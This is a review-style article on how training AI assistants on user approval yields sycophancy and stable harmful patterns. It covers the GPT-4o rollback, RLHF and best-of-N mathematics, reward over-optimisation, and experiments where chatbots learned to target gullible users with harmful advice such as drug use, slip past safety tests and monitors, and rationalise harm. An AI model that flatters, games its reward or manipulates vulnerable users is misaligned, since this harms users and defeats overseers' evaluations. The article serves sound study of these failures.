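# Training AI systems for user approval: how stable but harmful patterns arise

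## User approval as a training target, and what a degraded stable equilibrium is

Developers of AI assistants train their models partly to please users. They use an approval signal, a measure of how pleased users are, to steer training or decide which version of a model to release. Examples include thumbs-up clicks, the rate at which people come back, and the score of a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Training on approval has made assistants more fluent and easier to use. It can also lead to a pattern in which users rate the assistant well and return to it every day, but get less help than the same technology could give them. If that pattern comes back after small disturbances, it is a degraded stable equilibrium. The subject seems to have no settled name in the literature. Relevant research is spread across reward learning, recommender systems, experiments with human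 participants, and performative prediction, which studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict.

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows how users can approve of a model's behaviour even when it does not help them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with changes to memory and fresher data. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives some users the update and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and completed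 the rollout on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI believes the combined changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Return visits mattered as well as clicks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a New York Times report that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success, and that a candidate for the April update, called HH by staff, won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The newspaper's sources for this were four employees, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*.

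*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much help users lost, which none of the evidence above does. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with one of two chatbots. One affirmed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not. People who used the affirming chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. People reported these intentions straight after a single conversation, and counting them as a loss assumes that repair would have been good for them. Still, the affirming chatbot got higher ratings while making people less willing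 to repair the relationship, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have shipped it.

### How approval becomes a reward

The standard way to train a model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. This is called annotator feedback if the person is paid to compare answers, and user feedback if they are using the product. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback in RLHF.

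A choice between two answers is not yet a number that a training algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score r and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. The developer then trains a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score millions of new answers that no person has looked at. Its scores reflect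 whatever influenced people's choices, whether accuracy, a warm tone or agreement.

In the last step the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this could drag the assistant far from the model it started as, so the developer subtracts a penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

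average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the old one. The number β is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty weighs. The objective has an exact solution. The ideal new model takes the original probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(β × reward), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

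A larger β can turn a moderate preference among raters into near-uniform behavior in the model. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward one point higher for A. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, matching people's choices. At β = 3, it gives A 95% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution. Developers can also select for high reward without changing the model, by drawing several candidate answers and returning the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N.

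Thumbs-up ratings need a different first step, because users rate a single answer without comparing it with another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in its Meta AI chatbot. The team labelled each answer 1 if it had received the reaction and 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier to predict the probability of a 1. That probability served as a reward alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a Love reaction, so the team over-sampled them until they made up 10% of the one million training examples. They chose the signal partly because it correlates with retention. Users whose share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This link may not be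 causal, since people who were going to stay anyway may give Love reactions more readily.

Users can also supply comparisons. People involved in training GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal that the model learned from head-to-head choices that ChatGPT offered its users millions of times a day, according to an extract from *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*.

An approval signal can shape a model without being used in its training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company that releases an update only if retention rises is doing something very similar to one step of reinforcement learning, since it keeps changes that improve the score and discards the rest. The analogy holds, but release decisions apply much coarser pressure than training steps. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in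 about a year, whereas Han and colleagues ran on the order of 10,000 training steps for one model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, describes an intermediate approach in which the team judged models of user reactions unsuitable as a direct reward but kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

### Fixed points, stability and basins of attraction

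A ball on hilly ground can rest at the bottom of a valley or on the exact top of a hill, so both places are fixed points. Only the valley floor is stable, because the ball rolls back there after a light push, while even the lightest push on the hilltop makes it roll away and not return. A valley's basin of attraction is all the ground from which the ball rolls down to that valley's floor. A push that carries the ball over the ridge leaves it in a different valley.

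For an assistant, the position of the ball is the state of the whole arrangement: how the model tends to answer, and how users behave towards it. Call this state s, and let F be the rule that turns one round's state into the next. Then, for a state that is a single number,

fixed point: F(s) = s;  stable if |F′(s)| < 1

because the derivative F′ is the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one round.

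An invented example shows how a basin works. Let p be the share of an assistant's answers that flatter the user, and let the next round's share be p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), so that the more common style becomes more common still. A share of 60% rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, then more than 99%, while a share of 40% falls symmetrically towards zero. Shares of 0, ½ and 1 are all fixed points, but the derivative at ½ is 2, so small deviations from ½ roughly double each round. This makes ½ the ridge between the two basins, and an assistant that starts at 49% moves towards 0 while one that starts at 51% moves towards 1.

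*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves results about a system in which users' preferences change along with the model. In each round, a model offers several candidates, a user picks one, the next model trains on the picks, and users' preferences drift towards what the new model produces. An equilibrium is a model and a set of preferences that another round leaves unchanged. If developers train only on users' picks, any type of output with distinctive features and a large enough head start takes over completely, and which type does so depends on where the system began. If they mix in enough outside reference data every round, every starting point leads to the same equilibrium. These theorems assume a simplified model of users. The accompanying experiments used image generators and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

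The word "stable" has a weaker meaning in performative prediction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls a predictor performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own deployment generates gives the same predictor back. This makes it a fixed point of retraining, but doesn't require that nearby predictors move toward it. In his simplest case, which has no penalty on large predictions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the feedback coefficient c, which is how much the deployed model's own prediction raises the outcome it is later trained on. If c = 0.5, the distance halves every round. If c = 2, it doubles, so even a small deviation from the performatively stable predictor grows with retraining.

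A company that dislikes a pattern can withdraw the update that produced it or change the reward. Withdrawing the update restores the earlier model, but the next update may produce the same pattern unless the company also changes the reward signals, which shape the behavior that training favors.

### Worse than what?

Whether a pattern counts as degraded depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the benefit a user gets from an assistant, on some agreed scale, was 5 when she began, is 6 now that things have settled, and would be 8 with a version the provider could build from the models, data and methods it already has. The settled pattern is one point better than her starting state, but it is degraded by two points compared with the best reachable state.

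Two theorems from economic models of engagement, both about idealised users, show that comparing users only with their starting state can miss harm. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) analyses an emotional-support chatbot whose sceptical user would never engage with it without persuasion. The chatbot secures engagement by misleading the user some of the time, yet the user's expected payoff doesn't change. That payoff is an average over good and bad days, so a person misled on a particular day may well do worse. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) analyses a provider that supplies information so as to hold a user's attention for as long as possible. The provider takes the whole surplus, leaving the user no better off than if she could get no information at all. She is no worse off than at the start, but she is worse off than under any arrangement that let her keep part of the surplus.

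The definition of a degraded stable equilibrium compares the current state with a reachable alternative. This is the most useful of the baselines because it concerns what could be different, but anyone who calls an equilibrium degraded must show that a better state exists and that someone can reach it. The less affirming chatbot in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues provides such evidence for at least one kind of conversation.

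A third baseline is what users would endorse on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people who choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection, so they spend long sessions on a platform and get very little from them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same distinction to assistants and propose judging them by later outcomes, such as reduced regret and progress towards users' own goals.

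Users might still approve of a flattering assistant on reflection, however. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found across five studies with 3,075 participants that a majority, given the choice, preferred sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Someone who wants company more than advice might stand by that choice. But in the three-week study, users also grew less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, and it is not obvious that they would have accepted this effect had they foreseen it.

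A deeper difficulty with this standard is that the assistant may have shaped the views its users draw on when they reflect. In the model of Wei and colleagues, once one type of output has taken over, users' preferences have moved to fit it perfectly, and they give it the highest possible score. Because this would happen whichever type took over, users' approval at the end cannot show which outcome was better. A judge who relies on reflection therefore needs the views people held before the drift, or the views of people who were never exposed to the assistant.

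### Where a pattern can settle, and what counts as evidence

A pattern can become stable in four places. The first is the model's policy, which is its distribution over answers. Under a fixed reward, repeated training moves the policy toward the same optimum. That optimum can favour agreement if there is a reward tilt, meaning that endorsing a user's false belief earns a higher average reward than correcting it. The second is the retraining loop, which can settle when a deployed model shapes the user reactions its successor trains on, so that each generation reproduces the last. The third is users' own preferences and beliefs, which can settle as people get used to what the assistant gives them and come to want more of it. The fourth is the provider's incentives, which can settle when a company would lose customers by making its assistant less pleasing. Anderson and colleagues trace this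 pressure to retention targets and usage-based pricing.

Showing that a system is stable takes different evidence from showing that it is harmful. To show stability, a researcher disturbs the system and checks whether it returns to its earlier state, or proves that the update rule pulls nearby states toward it. To show harm, a researcher compares how users fare under the system with how they fare under an alternative. Goal misspecification means that the training objective ranks outcomes differently from what designers or users want. It implies neither stability nor harm, since a system with such an objective may never settle into a stable state.

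Hardt's theorems describe a case of stability without harm. Under suitable regularisation, a penalty that keeps predictions from growing too large, retraining converges towards the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, which in his example is the quality of a video. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of harm from a single exchange, but nobody then retrained a model on the ratings, so stability was not tested. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also leaves the question of stability open, because OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout and nobody observed whether further training on users' reactions would have brought the behaviour back.

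## How optimising a fixed reward model increases agreement

It is easiest to study how a pattern becomes stable in the model's policy, because everything else can be held fixed. Suppose the reward model stays fixed after its training and users do not change either. The theorems of Shapira and colleagues describe when training the policy then makes it agree with users' false beliefs more than the original model did.

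### Where training comes to rest

As before, the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability times exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original model's answers.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model endorses it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in 80%. Endorsements get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0, so the reward tilt is 1. At β = 1, the weight of endorsement is multiplied by 2.72, rising from 0.2 to 0.54, while the weight of correction stays at 0.8. Endorsement now makes up 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.80), or 40%, of answers. At β = 3, the multiplier is 20 and endorsement reaches 83%.

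Training stops at the ideal policy because no other policy scores as well. Shapira and colleagues show that, for any policy, the objective equals a constant minus (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ ideal policy). The KL term is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the score falls as the divergence grows. In the example at β = 1, a model that endorses 20% of the time scores 0.20, compared with 0.30 at 40% and 0.22 at 60%. If a disturbance moves the model away from the ideal policy in either direction, moving back raises its score. The ideal policy is therefore a stable fixed point, and training that follows the objective uphill reaches it from any starting share between 0 and 100%. The argument assumes that training can set every probability freely, but a real network has limited capacity and may stop somewhere else.

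The resting point also depends on which reference model the penalty uses. If a developer finishes one run at β = 1, makes the result the new reference model, and trains again on the same reward, the exponents add up. Each run's penalty limits only how far the model moves from the latest reference model, not its total drift from the original. Endorsement rises from 20% to 40% in the first run, then to 65% and 83% in the next two, and further runs take it towards 100%.

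### When endorsement grows

In practice rewards vary from answer to answer, and some corrections score better than some endorsements. The main theorem covers this case. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's belief and 0 for one that does not. Then

share of endorsement after training − share before = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the original model's answers, and it is positive when endorsing answers tend to carry larger weights. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.275 and Z is 1.344, so agreement rises by 20 percentage points. The proof also works if A is any other bounded trait, such as whether an answer contains a compliment, and the formula then gives the change in that trait.

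When A takes only the values 0 and 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀), where p is the original share of endorsing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(β × reward) of endorsing and non-endorsing answers. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny for a model that almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected, which holds at low β, but the protection weakens as β increases. With the same rewards as before, a model that endorses the false belief 1% of the time moves to 2.7% at β = 1 and 17% at β = 3.

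When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, which simplifies the condition further. Endorsement of a given false belief then rises if the reward tilt, a difference between two averages, is positive. It rises by roughly β × p(1 − p) × tilt. In the example with β = 1, this approximation gives 36%, while the exact answer is 40%.

Under stronger optimisation, average rewards can mislead, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high rewards. Suppose endorsements still earn 1, but one correction in twenty is brilliant and earns 3, while the rest earn 0. The average correction earns 0.15, so the tilt is clearly positive, and at β = 1 endorsement rises from 20% to 26%. At β = 2 it falls to 8%, because the brilliant corrections now make up most of the answers. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can make endorsement more common even when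 corrections earn more on average. A developer who measures only the tilt therefore knows which way a little optimisation will shift the answers, but has to look at the highest-scoring answers to know where strong optimisation leads.

### How raters' choices tilt the reward

Optimisation amplifies a tilt that is already in the reward, and in preference training the tilt comes from the raters. A comparison between two endorsing answers, or between two correcting ones, doesn't bear directly on which group deserves the higher score. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which the rater chooses between an answer that endorses the user's belief and one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues summarise them in one number:

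mixed-pair bias = average of log(P(endorsing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, the reward tilt equals this bias. The tilt of 1 in the worked example corresponds to raters who choose the endorsing answer in 73% of mixed pairs. Raters who choose it in only 55% produce a tilt of 0.2, which still raises endorsement from 20% to 31% at β = 3.

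The average is over log-odds, so it can favour a different side from a simple count of wins. For example, if nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is such crude flattery that it wins only 1% of the time, endorsement wins 54% of all mixed pairs, but the average log-odds and the tilt are both slightly below zero. Raters who mostly like agreement but strongly dislike its worst forms can therefore produce a reward that favours correction on average.

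People can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single set of scores fits such choices. When choices don't fit a single set of scores, the tilt and the bias can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the mixed-pair bias is 0.32 and the learned tilt is −0.07. They also prove that, if no choice is close to certain, the tilt must be positive whenever a positive bias exceeds a bound that grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

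Raters may favour answers that endorse a user's belief because agreement seems kinder, even when they know the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's misconception and mark the correction as a mistake. This should happen most often when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such feedback makes models more sycophantic than feedback from independent raters. They did not test the conjecture, but it is directly relevant to products that learn from thumbs-up clicks, because users who click are always judging answers to their own prompts.

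### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection optimises for reward when the model answers, without changing the model itself. In the worked example, an endorsement is selected if any candidate contains one, so the user gets a correction only if all N candidates are corrections. With four candidates, this happens 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, so endorsement rises from 20% to 59%. With 16 candidates, endorsement reaches 97%.

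The general result resembles the covariance theorem, with a different weight. An answer's quantile u is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. If ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability by N × u^(N−1). With N = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. This formula is exact for best-of-N, whereas the exponential formula describes a limit that training only approaches.

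Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, so the size of a reward difference does not affect the result. The table applies both methods to a model that originally endorses a false belief 20% of the time. For simplicity, all endorsing answers are assumed to earn one reward and all correcting answers another.

| Raters choose the endorsing answer in | Reward tilt | β = 1 | β = 3 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
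|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of mixed pairs | 1.0 | 40% | 83% | 59% | 97% |
| 55% of mixed pairs | 0.2 | 23% | 31% | 59% | 97% |
| 45% of mixed pairs | −0.2 | 17% | 12% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

With best-of-16 sampling, a slight preference among raters for agreement makes the selected response almost certain to agree with the user, while a slight preference against it almost eliminates agreement. This assumes that all agreeing responses get one reward and all other responses get another. Real rewards vary within each group, which blurs the ranking and makes the effect of a small preference much less abrupt.

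### What public reward models score higher

To test whether real reward models have such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks and added either a user's mistaken hint or a challenge. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. In the challenge version, the user objects to the assistant's answer and asks whether it is sure.

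For each prompt, the team generated 128 answers, 64 with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar across the three model sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user offered a hint.

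These figures depend on how the team produced the answers. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly and hedge less, and a reward model may give that style higher scores whatever the content. The team centred the scores within each prompt but did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts don't clearly involve a false belief. One asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing is hardly a factual error. The three reward models are also small and public, while commercial developers often use much larger private ones.

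On most of the remaining prompts, the reward favours correction, so optimisation should make the model less sycophantic. The team checked this by splitting the prompts according to the sign of their tilt and applying best-of-N to a separate instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the selected answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. This result is partly guaranteed, because the team used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the answers. But the test also shows that a tilt measured on answers written to take an assigned side held for answers that another model wrote without being told which side to take.

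Approval training therefore does not increase agreement on every prompt. Its overall effect on a product depends on how strongly the reward favours or penalises agreement on different prompts and how uncertain the original model is on them, so counting the prompts in each direction is not enough to determine it. In the one pair of models that the team compared directly, the version trained with reinforcement learning endorsed users' mistakes more often than the model it started from. The two may differ in more than the reward's preference for agreement, so this is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test.

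### A penalty on agreement

If the tilt comes from raters, the obvious remedy is to change the raters or their instructions, but Shapira and colleagues consider it often infeasible to remove human bias at the source. They derive a correction to the reward instead. They require that the trained model endorse a false belief no more often than the original did, and then look for the policy that meets this requirement while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. There is exactly one such policy, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief:

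λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the worked example, m₁ is exp(β) and m₀ is 1, so λ = 1. Endorsements then earn 1 − 1 = 0, the same as corrections, and the trained model endorses the belief 20% of the time at every β. When rewards vary within the groups, the right penalty changes with β. With the rare brilliant corrections, λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, where optimisation already reduces endorsement without a penalty.

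The penalty lowers the reward for every endorsing answer by the same amount, so training can still favour a clear endorsement over a muddled one and a tactful correction over a rude one. This keeps the new policy close to the ordinary one. But the penalty only prevents endorsements from becoming more common, so the original model's 20% endorsement rate remains after training.

Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average rate of endorsement from rising, although the rate may rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions need a detector that recognises endorsement during training, including soft endorsement through selective framing. The detector must also distinguish false beliefs from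 true ones, since penalising agreement with true beliefs would train the model to contradict people who are right. A faulty detector could be exploited like any other part of the reward, because training would favour answers that support the user's mistake in ways the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. The nearest evidence they cite is from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder corrections do. In the proof that the penalty produces the closest policy, closeness means KL divergence, which is only a stand-in for those benefits.

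### Over-optimisation, a different failure

The effects described so far can happen even when the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly. Over-optimisation, however, comes from the reward model's errors. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will overrate some kinds of answer, and strong optimisation trains the AI system to produce more of them. As optimisation continues, the score keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers rises at first and then falls.

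The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. True human preference is hard to measure over and over, so they let one fixed reward model play the part of the human raters. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons, a second "proxy" model learned from those labels, and the team optimised answers against the proxy while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

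gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If training continues to 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is gone. Best-of-N reached both the gain and the decline at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did.

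In these experiments, the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point gave little protection beyond limiting how far the model moved. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the gold score. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the assistant directly on the comparisons. They found that the same curve described how often GPT-4 judged the assistant's answers better than a human-written one.

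In an extreme case at OpenAI, described in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a team that included the researcher Paul Christiano accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model then steered every story it was given to a wedding party. The transitions were usually smooth, though at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. According to Christiano, the reward model was weak and much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of any story.

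The formula for the ideal policy shows why an initially rare ending can take over in this way. If a wedding has a one-in-a-million chance in the original model and earns one point more reward than any other ending, it ends 99.8% of stories at β = 20. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the incident and calls the wedding party an attractor. Here the word means an ending that stories drift towards, not a pattern that a model returns to when it is retrained. The team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and no users were involved.

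Optimising an imperfect reward model does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly and does no damage. The paper adds that, depending on where the errors lie, true quality may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

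Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not pinned down. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The gain is limited by whichever of the two is smaller, so K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Progress along this curve is slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

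The team tested the role of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, picking the best of up to 8,192 answers. √log M fitted the peak gold score closely, and far better than M or √M did. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peak grows slowly with M. The team also reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning, but did not train an assistant or use human preferences.

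Accounts of over-optimisation often include sycophancy. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists sycophantic agreement with padding and fabricated reasoning as strategies that drive the score away from true reward. This is right if true reward means accuracy. In the experiments with gold models, however, true reward means whatever the source of the comparisons prefers. If that source is a rater who likes being agreed with, an answer that endorses the rater's view is better by definition, and no amount of extra data from that rater will remove the bias towards agreement.

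More data could make the agreement worse. If Aouad and colleagues are right, a developer with more comparisons can optimise harder before the raters' true approval starts to fall, and with a positive tilt, harder optimisation produces more endorsement. In the worked example, where the reward model makes no errors, increasing β from 1 to 3 raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.83 but cuts the share of answers that correct the user's false belief from 60% to 17%. The developer sees no downturn in reward that would warn of the problem.

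## What models learn when users' own ratings are the reward

When paid annotators supply the comparisons, a model can only learn what pleases annotators in general. An annotator usually judges a conversation between the model and someone else, so the prompt contains no clues about the annotator. Users write their own prompts, which can contain clues about them, and some products also store notes about users between conversations. A model trained on users' ratings can therefore learn to treat people differently depending on what each one rewards.

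### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users to see what they would learn. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations in four environments:

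- In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, often with a strong wish to give in to it, and approves of answers that support the wish.
- In booking help, a user asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see.
- In advice on actions, a user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or skipping medication. Users who go ahead enjoy it, and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
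- In political questions, a user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes answers that share it.

The team trained the chatbot with repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data. In each round, the latest chatbot talked to simulated users, starting from 160 situations per environment. A language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down, and left out the rest. KTO then made the replies in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely, and the updated chatbot started the next round.

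The team trained each chatbot until its average rating levelled off, then evaluated the version with the highest rating, since a developer would probably release that one. Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, although it sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions and already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. Another encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The team also saw the same change in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

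Williams and colleagues had not expected harm to appear so quickly, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the chatbot produces, and the highest-rated replies often went against its safety training. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences among acceptable replies. A slightly more indulgent reply gets a slightly better rating, so training makes the chatbot a little more indulgent, and the next round starts from there.

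### Targeting the few users who reward harm

Not everyone would reward harmful replies, especially in therapy conversations, where many people would value a hard truth. The team therefore mixed two groups of users. Gameable users give positive feedback even when the chatbot wins it by harmful means, such as deception or encouraging self-damaging acts. The other users reward sound advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate answers.

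A small calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot has read about that user. Then

expected gain from a harmful reply = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive only when q is above ½. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, q is 2% for everyone and harmful replies lower its rating. If stored notes raise q to 90% for some users, harmful replies to those users raise its rating, but good advice remains the better choice for everyone else.

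In the main experiment, the chatbot could easily recognise gameable users because the notes described them as gullible or too dependent on it. Williams and colleagues then tried other clues, with half of all users gameable. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit people who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart from their next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users, so people who never rewarded harmful replies also received them when the chatbot failed to tell the groups apart.

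The chatbot found the 2% minority when the notes revealed who was in it. It used subtle clues in separate experiments, where the target group made up half the population. In a real product, the target group might be tiny and the clues subtle, which should make targeting harder.

### What tests and safeguards missed

Standard tests barely detected the change. One sycophancy test measures how far a user's hint shifts a model's accuracy on quiz questions. The original model scored 0.14, and a model trained on therapy talk with only gameable users scored 0.21. A model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, even though it encouraged those users to harm themselves. On a toxicity test, the three models scored 0.12, 0.18 and 0.10, in the same order. The test prompts contained no notes about a gullible user, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour.

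Reading real conversations would help, but a random sample can easily miss a small group. If 2% of conversations are harmful, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding none. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs on the kinds of conversation the model was trained on. In practice only the developer can do this, since outsiders don't have the training conversations.

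The team also tried to prevent the harm by mixing publicly available safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations, but it improved the test scores to 0.06 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity, both better than the original model's. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that training had made the model safer.

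Filtering the training data worked better and often reduced harm. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful, whatever the user's rating. The team tried filters based on a plain instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried adding the rejected conversations to the bad examples. No version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

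A developer might also read a model's written reasoning for signs of manipulation. The team took a chatbot trained on users of whom 10% were gameable and asked it to explain its aims in a private scratchpad before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and in one case reasoned that a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction needed the drug to keep his job. The scratchpad instructions were unusually insistent, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, a monitor that checked only for openly bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

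### How far simulated users can be trusted

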